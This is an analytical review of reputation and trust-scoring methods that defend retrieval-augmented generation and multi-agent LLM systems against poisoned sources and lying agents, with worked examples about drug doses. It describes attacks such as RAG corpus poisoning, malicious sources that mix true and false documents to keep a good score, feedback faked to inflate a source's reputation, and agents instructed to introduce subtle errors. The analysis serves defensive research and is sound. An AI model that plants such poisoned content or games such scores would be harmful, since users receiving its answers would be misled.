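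Over many rounds, the unfair debits may cancel out. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time when both selected documents are true and 30 per cent when one of them is false. If every document has the same f(d), an honest source gains points on average as long as more than half of the answers it contributes to are right. Its score falls on average if more than two-thirds of its selected documents appear beside a false one. An attacker could cause this by getting its own documents into the final selection whenever B2's are there.

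If the update works exactly as published, RORA also penalizes helpful sources and rewards misleading ones when the server's answer is wrong. For example, B2's guidance might score 1.1 because it makes the correct answer easier to predict, while M1's document might score −0.2 because it makes the correct answer harder to predict. When the server's answer is wrong, the rule subtracts these scores, so B2 loses 1.1 points and M1 gains 0.2. Since RORA already requires the correct answer, the server could avoid this problem by adding f(d) to each source's score whether or not the final answer was right.

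### Sources that stop producing evidence

The scores also affect which evidence the server collects next, since only sources that reach the final selection have their scores updated. An early lead can grow as a result. If one source reaches 10.12 while the other five are still at 10, normalisation gives the leader a score of 1 and the others 0. With α at 0.5, a document from the leader with a relevance score of 0.5 then gets a final score of 0.75, while a document from another source with a relevance score of 0.9 gets 0.45.

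Sampling can also leave a source with few queries. If B1 reaches a usefulness score of 100 and the other nine sources in the example stay at 10, B1 has a 53 per cent chance of being the first source drawn, and each of the others has about a 5 per cent chance. An honest source that is scored too low then supplies few documents that could correct the mistake, so the mistake can last much longer than it would for an overrated source, which keeps supplying documents that could expose it. The server could reserve some queries for sources picked at random, but some of those would go to malicious sources.

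In the experiments with the 3B model, relying too heavily on the scores lowered accuracy, which fell to about 34 per cent when α was 1.0 and relevance no longer counted. When dRAG sampled only one source per query, it did worse than the pooled system with no scores. Its accuracy rose as it sampled more sources, up to five, but dropped when it queried all six. The paper attributes this drop to the loss of usefulness-based sampling.

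### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

A server could assign blame more fairly by finding which documents caused the error. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool that does this. Given a question and the wrong answer a user reported, it ranks the stored texts by their similarity to the question and divides them into groups as large as the set the model normally reads. It then has the model answer from each group in turn, and stops adding groups once enough of them have led to an answer other than the reported one. This narrows the search from a collection that can contain millions of texts to a small set of suspect texts.

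RAGOrigin then gives each suspect text a responsibility score, which is the average of three normalised measures. Two measure how well the text matches the question, one using the retriever's vectors and the other using meaning. The third measures how strongly the text leads the model to give the reported wrong answer. A clustering method separates the poisoned texts from the rest, so nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many texts are poisoned.

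In the drug example, B2's guidance and M1's false document both match the question, but only M1's document makes the answer "400 mg" more likely. The server could then take points from M1 alone. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and against fifteen attacks, including three they designed to evade it. They report high accuracy throughout.

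RAGOrigin can't distinguish an attacker's text from an honest mistake such as B1's outdated leaflet. It also assumes that the user's report is honest and that poisoning caused the error. If the model misread B2's 40 mg as 4 mg, there would be no false text to find. Because the search starts only after a wrong answer, it gives no credit to good documents.

### Spreading a few labels over many documents

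Users rate few answers, so most documents in a large collection would never receive feedback. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) addresses this with TrustPropRAG, which starts from labels on some documents and uses relations between documents to estimate how far to trust the others. It uses a natural language inference model to link documents that support or contradict each other. It also links documents from the same source, on the assumption that they deserve similar trust.

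Each document i has a trust score, τᵢ, between 0 and 1. TrustPropRAG chooses all the scores together to make this total as small as possible:

sum over supporting pairs of w × (τᵢ − τⱼ)²

\+ sum over contradicting pairs of w × (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)²

\+ λ × sum over labelled documents of (τᵢ − y)²

The weight w is the confidence in the link. The target y is 0.9 for a document marked reliable and 0.1 for one marked unreliable. λ weights the labels and is set to 1. The first part pulls the scores of supporting documents together, and the second pushes the scores of contradicting documents apart.

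Suppose a pharmacist marks B2's guidance as reliable. The system has detected that B6's guidance supports B2's and that M1's document contradicts B6's, but not the contradiction between B2's and M1's. With every w equal to 1, the total is smallest when B2's and B6's documents score 0.9 and M1's scores 0.1, so the pharmacist's one label also affects the scores of two documents that nobody rated.

Li and Chen tested the method on 300 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions had false documents written to contradict the true answer. In one comparison, they gave labels to 30 per cent of the documents and measured how much each part of the method added. These are averages, in per cent, over MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers:

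| Method | Correct answers | True documents in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31 | 51 |
| Labels without propagation | 36 | 62 |
| Labels spread through support and contradiction | 44 | 79 |
| Same-source links added | 49 | 92 |

The third row is better evidence than the fourth. MS MARCO and Natural Questions don't record sources, so Li and Chen invented them, and no invented source had both true and false documents. One correct label therefore showed whether everything else from the same source was true. Linking documents by source would mislead the system about M1, which mixes false documents with true ones to protect its record, and about B1's old leaflet. The support and contradiction links still helped considerably, even though the inference model found only about a fifth of the contradictions and roughly a third of those it reported were wrong.

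The labels came from the researchers' knowledge of which documents were false, so no users took part. The collections held between 805 and 1,037 documents, and labelling 30 per cent of a collection of millions would be unrealistic. On MS MARCO, however, most of the improvement came from labelling the first 10 per cent. In a test on 100 questions with real disagreements between web pages, TrustPropRAG answered 59 correctly and ReliabilityRAG answered 56, a difference too small to mean much.

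### Scoring agents by their contribution

The same approach works for agents that write or discuss answers. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start each agent with a default credibility, such as 0.5, and update it after every question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward ranges from −1 for a misleading team answer to 1 for a good one, and η is the learning rate. If agents don't communicate, the system can compute their contributions as Shapley values by checking how the reward changes when it leaves agents out. If they do communicate, it would have to rerun the discussion for every possible team to compute these values, so a language model estimates each agent's contribution from the conversation instead. With η at 0.1, an agent with a credibility of 0.5 and a contribution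 of 0.4 would go to 0.52 after a good answer and 0.48 after a bad one. On the next question, a coordinating model receives these scores with the agents' answers.

The worked examples in the paper's appendix follow a slightly different rule from the formula. In one round, the five agents' contributions were 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the team's answer was wrong. Under the formula, no agent's score should have risen, but the first two agents gained about 2 per cent, the next two lost about 2 per cent, and the last stayed the same. These changes fit a rule that counts only how far a contribution is above or below an equal share of 0.2. Such a rule would help an honest agent that the team ignored, since its score would rise when the team was wrong.

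The same round shows how much the scores depend on the estimated shares. The team answered C, but the correct answer was B. One agent had supported C throughout, yet its score didn't change because the judge gave it a contribution of exactly 0.2. Another had started with B and kept it through three exchanges before abandoning it, but it lost 2 per cent because the judge gave it a contribution of 0.4.

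### Results with mostly hostile agents

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a coordinator that saw credibility scores with one that didn't, using three small models, two communication arrangements and four sets of questions. Most of the experiments used two faithful agents and three that were instructed to introduce subtle errors. The scores raised accuracy in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by 5 to 20 percentage points, and lowered it by 7 points in the other. When the agents answered without talking to each other, the gain in fully correct answers was smaller, 2 to 6 points on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

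A plain majority vote also did well, although three of the five agents were hostile. It came second to credibility scoring on multiple-choice questions and beat it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that hostile agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, possibly because faithful agents persuaded them. The three hostile agents therefore did not always all vote for a false answer. An attacker that never changed its position would be a harder test.

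On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed at about 31 per cent as the number of hostile agents varied from one to four, while the simpler methods never exceeded 24 per cent. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25 per cent. The paper presents the steady accuracy as stability, but it is weak evidence that the scores had found the honest agents, because accuracy was barely better than guessing and no better with one hostile agent than with four.

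### Pooling evidence from several agents

Credibility scoring of this kind needs a central record and a judge that every agent trusts. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RAPS in which each agent instead keeps its own ratings of the others. When one agent passes work to another, a language model acting for the first agent checks the result and records it as good or bad. In one example, an agent assigned a positive speed to cars in standstill traffic, and the agent that had passed it the problem then rated it lower.

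Each rating comes from two counts, one for bad results (x) and one for good ones (y), both starting at 1. Before adding a new result, the agent doing the rating multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that recent behaviour counts for more. The rating is x/(x + y), so a higher number means worse behaviour. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68 after one bad result and 0.77 after a second. RAPS sends work only to agents with a rating below 0.7, so two bad results at the start are enough to exclude an agent. The agent that rated it then stops sending it work, and so gets no new first-hand evidence that could correct a mistaken rating.

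An agent can also ask others about a peer it has seldom worked with. It compares each report with its own current rating:

difference between the two ratings ÷ √(sum of their variances)

If the result exceeds a set limit, the agent treats the report as suspect and counts this against the witness. It adds the counts from acceptable reports to its own at a reduced weight, so that they don't overwhelm its own observations. It can also accept a report that fails the test if earlier reports have led it to trust the witness.

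The test is weakest when an agent has little experience of its own. Suppose a witness falsely reports 1 bad result and 9 good ones for M1's agent. An agent still at its starting counts of 1 and 1 gets a test value of 1.3, because its own rating is uncertain. An agent with counts of 8 bad and 2 good gets 4.6. With a limit of 2, the inexperienced agent would accept the report and the experienced one would treat it as suspect. The test would also reject an honest warning that a previously reliable agent had started to lie, because the warning would conflict with everything the recipient had seen.

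Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 general-knowledge questions by replacing some agents' instructions with orders to lie. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Truthful and lying agents | RAPS without ratings | RAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 and 2 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

These results with a lying majority are much stronger than those for credibility scoring, probably because an agent checks each result itself, so liars gain nothing by outnumbering the others. The checking model also suited the task, since the same language model answered 81.7 per cent of the questions correctly on its own. That is close to the 83.0 per cent RAPS achieved with three liars among five, so the ratings mostly kept the liars from doing damage. A checker could do much less about a hospital's private records, which it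 cannot verify from memory.

The experiment doesn't show how much the pooling of reports contributed. The agents lied in their answers, but no test had them give false reports about each other. The published algorithm resets every rating at the start of each question, so RAPS learns only from repeated exchanges within that question. Li and colleagues mention carrying ratings over between sessions only as a possible extension.

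### When the feedback is wrong

All these methods depend on verdicts that may be mistaken. If users' mistakes flip a fraction e of right-or-wrong verdicts at random, the expected difference in score between honest and malicious sources shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. With 40 per cent of verdicts wrong, a fifth of the difference remains, and the server needs about 25 times as many verdicts to be equally confident. The difference disappears if half the verdicts are wrong, and it reverses only if more than half are.

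Li and Chen found similar tolerance in TrustPropRAG. Even with 40 per cent of the labels wrong, it gave more correct answers than it did without feedback. The wrong labels were random, so correct labels elsewhere in the graph could outweigh them. A deliberate error in the right place does more harm. In the earlier example with three documents, suppose the attacker gets M1's false document marked as reliable. The best compromise then gives B2's true document and M1's false one the same score, 0.7, and gives B6's guidance only 0.5, although nobody complained about it.

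An attacker can also manufacture good feedback. M1's operator could pose as a user, ask questions that M1's documents answer correctly, and mark each answer as right. In dRAG, this would raise M1's reliability score each time M1's document reached the final selection. The system stores its scores on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can alter, and the queried sources must sign each update. These safeguards confirm that an update belongs to a real query, so they would not block feedback on the operator's own queries. Updating one source's score cost about 2.6 US cents in October 2025, so a thousand false endorsements would cost about 26 dollars. Several services can share the same scores, so the false feedback could also harm users of other services.

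Better attribution doesn't solve this problem. If a user falsely reports that 40 mg is wrong, a method like RAGOrigin could trace the answer to B2 and B6 because their documents support it. The server would then take points from sources that were right.

Systematic bias is more damaging than random error because its effect grows over repeated rounds. If a judging model learned the old limit of 60 mg in training and has no newer reference, it would mark down every answer based on B2's current guidance and reward those based on B1's old leaflet.

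When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the 3B Llama model as the judge, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent for the agents that had done best. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contribution scores for five agents. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o mini often gave full marks to code that didn't work. On a sample of 50 of these problems, a single agent solved 32 per cent before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved at most 16 per cent. A more capable judge would make fewer such mistakes, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be more effective to have the judge answer the questions itself.

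## How does a score accumulate, and how many rounds does separation take?

The server gets verdicts on documents from agreement between sources and from feedback on answers, and it must combine each source's verdicts into one score. A verdict is a number from 0 (the server rejects the document) to 1 (the server accepts it). If each source's behavior stays the same across rounds, its verdicts have a long-run average. How quickly the scores separate then depends on the update rule, the gap between these averages, and the amount of independent evidence in each round.

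### Five update rules

The simplest rule is a running average:

score = sum of verdicts ÷ number of verdicts

When a source's score is the simple average of its verdicts, every verdict has the same weight regardless of age, and the score stays between 0 and 1. RA-RAG's reliability estimate is an average of this kind, computed in one batch. A new source has no score until its first verdict, and a yes-or-no verdict then sets the score to 1 or 0.

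Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for online marketplaces that avoids this jump. If r is the total of positive feedback and s the total of negative feedback, then

score = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible value of the source's true acceptance rate is. The curve starts flat, which puts a new source at 0.5, and narrows as evidence arrives. Its standard deviation measures the remaining uncertainty:

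uncertainty = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ (r + s + 3))

A source with seven accepted documents and one rejected one scores 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.12. With seventy accepted and ten rejected, it scores 0.87 with an uncertainty of 0.04. A new source and a source with fifty accepted and fifty rejected documents both score 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.29 for the new source and 0.05 for the other. Feedback can be fractional, so a document with a credibility of 0.8 can add 0.8 to the accepted count r and 0.2 to the rejected count s.

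SecureCollaRAG, the system that Wang and colleagues built, uses exponential smoothing:

new score = b × old score + (1 − b) × average credibility of the source's documents this round

The retention, b, is the fraction of the old score that the server keeps. With b at 0.9, evidence from ten rounds ago has 35 per cent of the weight of the newest evidence. Designers often want old evidence to fade in case a source changes its behaviour. The score stays between 0 and 1, and the designer chooses the starting value for a new source.

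Additive rules, such as dRAG's, keep a running total of points. According to Jøsang and Ismail, eBay's ratings worked this way. The total has no upper limit, and it mixes quality with volume. If each accepted document adds a point and each rejected one subtracts a point, a source with 200 accepted and 50 rejected gains 150 points, while one with 40 accepted and none rejected gains 40. A newcomer with a fixed starting total also falls further behind established sources as they collect points.

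The weighted majority algorithm, which Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, multiplies weights instead. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, describe a version in which the true answer becomes known after each question and every source that gave it has its weight multiplied by a constant:

new weight = old weight × e^η if the source was right

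The logarithm of a weight is therefore η times the number of correct answers. With η at 0.1, a source that has been right 80 times has a weight of e^8, or about 2,981, while one that has been right 30 times has a weight of about 20. A newcomer with a weight of 1 would have almost no influence beside either, so a server that admits new sources would have to give them a higher starting weight.

Dividing each weight by the total gives shares between 0 and 1. *Optimization with Multi-sourced Information and Unknown Reliability* (Guo, Jiang and Shen, 2025) also uses trust weights that sum to 1, to make decisions from several forecasts. Such shares only compare sources with each other, so ten equally good sources would have 0.1 each, as would ten equally bad ones.

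The table applies the five rules to the same record. Smoothing uses a retention of 0.9, a starting score of 0.5 and one document per round. Its result is the average over all possible orders of the verdicts. The additive rule starts at 10 and moves by one point per document, and the multiplicative rule uses an η of 0.1.

| Rule | New source | 1 of 1 accepted | 8 of 10 accepted | 80 of 100 accepted |
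|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | none | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beta | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Additive points | 10 | 11 | 16 | 70 |
| Multiplicative weight | 1 | 1.11 | 2.23 | 2,981 |

The first three rules estimate the source's acceptance rate, and their estimates all end close to 0.8. Scores under the last two rules keep growing as long as the source keeps supplying good documents, so a fixed threshold sets a different standard in each round.

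### Starting values when evidence is sparse

The beta rule treats a newcomer as if it already had one positive and one negative verdict. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026), in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, use an adjustable version of this idea at the software company SAP. Their system stores lessons from programming work as question-and-answer memories, which other coding agents retrieve later. Agents and people can vote each memory up or down, and the votes enter its trust score through this formula:

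B = (v × R + m × C) ÷ (v + m)

v is the number of votes, and R is the share of them that are positive. C is the value the system assumes before any votes, and m is the number of votes this assumption counts as. Setting C to 0.5 and m to 2 gives Jøsang and Ismail's rule.

The choice of m matters most when votes are few. With C at 0.5 and m at 2, one positive vote raises B from 0.50 to 0.67. With m at 10, one positive vote raises B only to 0.55, and ten in a row raise it to 0.75. A large m therefore protects a good memory's score from one or two hostile votes, but it keeps a bad memory's score high for longer. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that agents may receive incorrect guidance before enough negative votes accumulate. Agents must also take an extra step to vote after using a memory, which is likely to reduce the number of votes.

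Dhanyamraju and Raghav score each memory separately, rather than the person or team that contributed it. A score for each contributor would use much more evidence. Suppose a malicious contributor has twenty memories in the store, each with two negative votes. With C at 0.5 and m at 10, each memory still has a B of 0.42, whereas pooling the forty votes would give the contributor 0.10. Dhanyamraju and Raghav combine B with the memory's age, examples and caveats to get a trust score from 0 to 10, but have not yet calibrated that score against success on later tasks.

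### Exponential smoothing round by round

Suppose the retention is 0.9, every source starts at 0.5, and the long-run credibilities are 0.818 for benign sources and 0.287 for malicious ones, the average scores that Wang and colleagues report under one of their attacks. Ignoring chance variation, the score after t rounds is

score = long-run credibility + (start − long-run credibility) × 0.9^t

Subtracting the malicious score from the benign one removes the starting value, so the gap is

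gap = 0.531 × (1 − 0.9^t)

| Rounds | Benign score | Malicious score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.479 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.413 | 0.217 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.361 | 0.346 |
| 22 | 0.787 | 0.308 | 0.479 |
| 50 | 0.816 | 0.288 | 0.528 |

The gap reaches 90 per cent of its final size after 22 rounds. The number of rounds depends entirely on the retention. It would take 4 rounds with a retention of 0.5 and 230 with 0.99. Wang and colleagues ran 50 rounds per trial but don't state the retention they used. At 0.99, the gap after 50 rounds would be 0.21, only 39 per cent of its final size.

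They also give two starting values, 0.5 in one passage and 1 in another. If all sources start at the same value, the choice doesn't change the gap, but it does change which sources a fixed threshold misjudges at first. Suppose the server distrusts any source below 0.5525, the midpoint between the two long-run credibilities. If scores start at 0.5, the server distrusts every source at first, and benign sources pass the threshold after 2 rounds. If scores start at 1, it trusts every source at first, and malicious sources stay above the threshold until the tenth round.

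In SecureCollaRAG, the neural network that rates a source's documents takes the source's current score as an input, so each new rating may partly repeat earlier ones. If, for illustration, a document's credibility were half new evidence and half the source's current score, the effective retention would rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and the gap between sources' scores would take 45 rounds instead of 22 to reach 90 per cent of its final size.

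### The noise that remains

Real scores also vary by chance, because some queries suit a source better than others and the document checker makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove that a smoothed score converges to the source's long-run credibility, but their proof assumes that the source's average credibility in each round also converges to that value. If the round averages keep varying, the score does too.

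The size of this variation follows from writing out the smoothed score. After many rounds, the starting value has faded and the score is

(1 − b) × (newest evidence + b × previous + b² × the one before + …)

If the rounds are independent and one round's evidence has variance V, the variance of the score is

(1 − b)² × (1 + b² + b⁴ + …) × V = (1 − b)² ÷ (1 − b²) × V = (1 − b) ÷ (1 + b) × V

When b is 0.9, this variance is V/19, the same as for an average over 19 rounds. It stays at V/19 whether the score has run for 50 rounds or 5,000, while the variance of a running average would fall to V/5,000 after 5,000 rounds.

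With a gap of 0.531 and one yes-or-no verdict per round, this noise would put a malicious source on the wrong side of the midpoint in only about 1 per cent of rounds. The noise is a serious problem when the gap is small. If the server accepts 55 per cent of documents from benign sources and 45 per cent from malicious ones, the smoothed score has a standard deviation of 0.11, but the midpoint is only 0.05 from each group's average. Every source would then be on the wrong side about a third of the time, however long the system ran. A retention of about 0.996 would cut this to 1 per cent, but the gap would need roughly 620 rounds to reach 90 per cent of its final size.

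Jøsang and Ismail's rule has the same limit if the server gives older results less weight, as RAPS does. With RAPS's factor of 0.9, r + s can never exceed 10, so the score of a source whose documents are all accepted would level off at 11/12, or about 0.92, and its uncertainty would never fall below 0.08.

### How many verdicts are enough?

A running average has no such floor, so we can calculate how many verdicts it needs for a given level of confidence. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent verdicts between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of n verdicts misses its expected value by at least d in a given direction is at most e^(−2nd²).

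With the threshold at the midpoint, a source ends up on the wrong side only if its average is off by half the gap, so d = gap ÷ 2. Requiring the chance of this to be at most 1 per cent gives

e^(−n × gap² ÷ 2) ≤ 0.01, and so n ≥ 2 × ln(100) ÷ gap² = 9.21 ÷ gap²

To have a 99 per cent chance of being on the right side, a source needs 33 verdicts if the gap is 0.531 and about 920 if it is 0.1. Halving the gap quadruples the number of verdicts needed. For a 99 per cent chance that all ten sources in the example are on the right side at once, each needs 49 verdicts at a gap of 0.531.

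The inequality is conservative because it covers every possible pattern of verdicts. Nineteen verdicts per source are enough if each is yes or no and the acceptance rates are exactly 0.818 and 0.287. For the gap of 0.1, about 540 per source would be enough.

The midpoint is a favourable threshold, but finding it requires rough estimates of how benign and malicious sources score. If the threshold were set at 0.7 instead, benign sources would average only 0.118 above it, and the inequality would require 166 verdicts for each of them.

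### Why five documents are not five verdicts

The five documents that a source returns in a round can share the same error, because they answer the same query and come from the same collection, and may even be passages from the same page. An outdated section on one drug in B1's collection could make all five wrong, and M1's operator could put the same false dose in all five. The documents therefore shouldn't count as five independent verdicts. If they did, 33 verdicts would take only seven rounds.

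SecureCollaRAG's checker can add to the problem because it compares each document's length and keywords with the median for all the documents in that round. An unusual round can therefore change the scores of all five documents at once.

If the verdicts on any two of the five documents have a correlation of c, the five are worth

5 ÷ (1 + 4c)

independent verdicts. The table shows how many rounds a source then needs for 99 per cent confidence. The middle two rows are approximations, since Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence.

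| Correlation within a round | Independent verdicts per round | Rounds, gap of 0.531 | Rounds, gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 185 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 14 | 369 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 20 | 553 |
| 1 | 1 | 33 | 922 |

Correlation between rounds is worse because extra rounds can't remove it. Suppose any two verdicts on the same source have a correlation of 0.1, even if they come from different rounds, as could happen with the cancer centre that the checker keeps flagging. Then n verdicts are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + 0.1 × (n − 1)) independent ones. That number stays below 10 however large n becomes, so the server would never reach the equivalent of 33 independent verdicts on that source.

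Jøsang and Ismail's method requires independent feedback, which they note rules out counting the same feedback twice. Their rule does allow feedback to have different weights, so a cautious server can give each of the five documents a weight of 0.2 and count the round as one verdict. A newcomer with five accepted documents would then score 0.67 instead of 0.86.

If a specialist contributes to only one query in fifty, its status would remain undecided for a long time, because it would need 350 rounds to provide 33 verdicts if its five documents were independent, and 1,650 rounds if they always agreed. The smoothing formula is undefined for a round in which a source sends nothing, because there are no documents to average. The server should leave the score unchanged in such rounds. If it entered a zero instead, 49 empty rounds would lower an honest specialist's score from 0.818 to less than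 0.01.

### Deciding as soon as the evidence suffices

Hoeffding's figure of 33 applies to a server that waits for 33 verdicts and then checks the average once. The guarantee does not hold if the server checks after every verdict and excludes a source the first time its average drops below the threshold. A benign source with an acceptance rate of 0.818 would then have an 18 per cent chance of being excluded after its first document, because its average is 0 if that document is rejected.

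Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every verdict. For each verdict, the server computes how much more likely that verdict is for a benign source than for a malicious one. With acceptance rates of 0.818 for benign sources and 0.287 for malicious ones, an acceptance is 2.85 times as likely for a benign source, and a rejection is 3.92 times as likely for a malicious one. The server starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 2.85 for each accepted document and divides it by 3.92 for each rejected one. It decides that the source is benign when the score reaches 99 and malicious when it falls to 1/99, which keeps each error rate to about 1 per cent.

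Five accepted documents in a row are enough to classify a source as benign, and four rejected in a row are enough to classify it as malicious. On average, the test needs seven or eight verdicts on documents for either kind of source, compared with 19 for a test of fixed size. At acceptance rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it needs about 225, compared with 540. The test needs fewer verdicts on average because it settles clear cases quickly, though mixed records take longer.

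The test depends on the two acceptance rates, which the server must have in advance. An honest source with unusual content might have an acceptance rate of 0.57, about halfway between them. The test would still reach a decision, after about fifteen verdicts on average, and would classify the source as malicious about half the time. The 1 per cent error rate would not apply, because the source has neither of the two acceptance rates. A server can reduce this risk by treating a source as undecided if its accepted share stays far from both rates.

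Correlated documents are also riskier when decisions come quickly. If the server counts five documents from one round as five verdicts, a single round is enough to clear M1 permanently after a good result or condemn B1 after a bad one. Counting each round once would avoid this but would take several more rounds.

### The trust rule in SuperLocalMemory

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a running score for agents that write to a shared memory on a user's own computer. Agents start with a trust of 1.0, and the system stops any agent below 0.3 from writing or deleting. After each signal about an agent's behaviour, the rule is

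new trust = old trust + δ ÷ (1 + 0.01 × n)

where n is the number of signals so far and δ is the size of the signal. Consistent writes add 0.01, for example, while flagged content subtracts 0.03. The division makes each step slightly smaller than the last.

This rule is additive with shrinking steps, and nothing in the formula keeps trust between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj calls the framework Bayesian, but the rule doesn't calculate a posterior, which is an estimate that combines a starting assumption with the evidence. A newcomer's trust also falls slowly. If every signal is flagged content, trust is 0.304 after 26 signals and 0.280 after the 27th, so a malicious agent could have 26 pieces of content flagged and still be able to write.

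A steady mix of good and bad behaviour may not lower trust at all. An agent that makes three consistent writes for each piece of flagged content gains 0.03 and loses 0.03, apart from the small effect of the shrinking steps, so its trust would stay close to 1.0 even though a quarter of its signals are bad. A beta score for the same agent would settle near 0.75, clearly below that of an agent with no flagged content.

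Bhardwaj tested a beta score, which started at 2/3, in simulations with ten agents and 200 operations per agent. With this score, four bad signals in a row would lower a new agent's score below 0.3. When one agent poisoned the memory, the nine benign agents averaged 0.946 and the poisoner scored 0.048, a gap of 0.898. No benign agent fell below the limit. These results don't show how the slower additive rule would perform.

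The simulated evidence was also very clear. If each operation counted once, about 95 per cent of the benign agents' operations and 4 per cent of the poisoner's must have counted as good. By Hoeffding's inequality, 12 independent verdicts are enough to separate the agents when the difference is that large, so 200 operations would do so under almost any sensible rule. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the system can recognise a harmful memory.

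In another simulation, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then added contradictory content for the next 100. Bhardwaj reports a final trust of 0.249, but counting good and bad operations equally would give about 0.50. A result of 0.249 would require each bad operation to count about three times as much as a good one, and the paper's description of the test includes no such weighting.

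Each stored memory records its author's trust score at the time of writing. The first false memory from a new malicious agent would therefore carry the maximum trust of 1.0, and blocking the agent later would not by itself remove that memory. However, each memory also records who wrote it, so a user can find and isolate everything from one agent. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a newer version of the software, so the figures for the earlier trust rule may not apply to it.

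## How well did accumulated scores separate sources in SecureCollaRAG?

The scores of 0.818 and 0.287 in the smoothing example come from SecureCollaRAG, which Wang and colleagues published in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the ACM Web Conference in April 2026. They attacked the system in three ways and reported the average scores of benign and malicious sources for each. The averages were far apart every time, though they were closest when the attack made small changes to true documents. The experiment doesn't show how much the running scores helped the system reject false documents.

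### From documents to source scores

In each round, the server collects documents from every source and treats each document as a node in a graph. It links two documents if their similarity exceeds a set limit. The formula combines how close they are in meaning and in category (such as cardiology):

similarity = α × similarity in meaning + (1 − α) × similarity in category

The server also computes twelve features for each document. Eight describe its content: length, two keyword measures, how common its category is in that round, and four measures of emotional tone. Three describe its position in the graph, such as how many links it has. The last combines word frequencies with context to catch statements that sound plausible but are off topic. Several features compare the document with the round's median using the formula ln(1 + value ÷ median), so a document of median length gets 0.69 and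 one ten times as long gets only 2.40. None of the features checks a fact directly. M1's document with the false dose of 400 mg could have nearly the same length, keywords and tone as B2's guidance, which gives 40 mg.

A graph neural network, trained on documents labelled as benign or malicious, then gives each document a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on its features and the documents linked to it. Wang and colleagues describe their method as essentially a vote, but a trained network can also learn what poisoned documents look like. In their plots of the PoisonedRAG attack, the malicious documents lay closer together than the benign ones. A plain vote would raise their scores for agreeing, whereas the network can learn to lower them. It might then also give low scores to documents from honest hospitals that had all copied the same leaflet.

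A language model audits any document whose credibility falls in an uncertain middle range. The auditor gives the document a penalty from 0 to 1 for conflicts with common sense, and the network uses the penalty to score the document again. The auditor relies on general knowledge and has no special training in medicine or finance. The server discards documents below a threshold and passes the rest to the model that writes the answer. It then updates the source scores by exponential smoothing.

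A low reliability score doesn't exclude a source. It influences later rounds only through the credibility that the network gives to the source's documents.

### When the score influences its own evidence

The network receives a source's current and previous reliability scores along with the features of its documents. Wang and colleagues write that the scores also change the links between documents, although their formula for the links contains only the two similarities. Either way, the same document can get a lower credibility if its source has a bad record, and that lower credibility then reduces the source's score further.

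*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes this pattern as a feature feedback loop and gives lending as an example. A lender uses an applicant's credit score to decide on a loan, and the score later rises or falls depending on whether the applicant repays it. Repayment is at least evidence from outside the scoring system, but in SecureCollaRAG the new evidence comes from the same network that just took the old score as input, so fifty rounds don't provide fifty independent assessments.

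A strong loop can also make a source's starting value permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that the network gave every document from a source this credibility:

credibility = σ(8 × (score − 0.5) − 1)

σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A document from a source with a score of 0.5 then has a credibility of 0.27, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. Smoothing lowers the source's score to about 0.01 if it starts at 0.5, but if it starts at 1, the same documents leave it at 0.90, however many rounds follow.

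In a loop this strong, the choice between the paper's two conflicting starting values would determine which sources the server ends up trusting. Wang and colleagues don't report how heavily the trained network relies on the scores.

### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues used four datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MediNote (30,000 records based on clinical notes) and Finance Alpaca (6,471 financial instructions and responses). They divided the documents unevenly among the sources to imitate institutions with different specialities. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B generated the answers.

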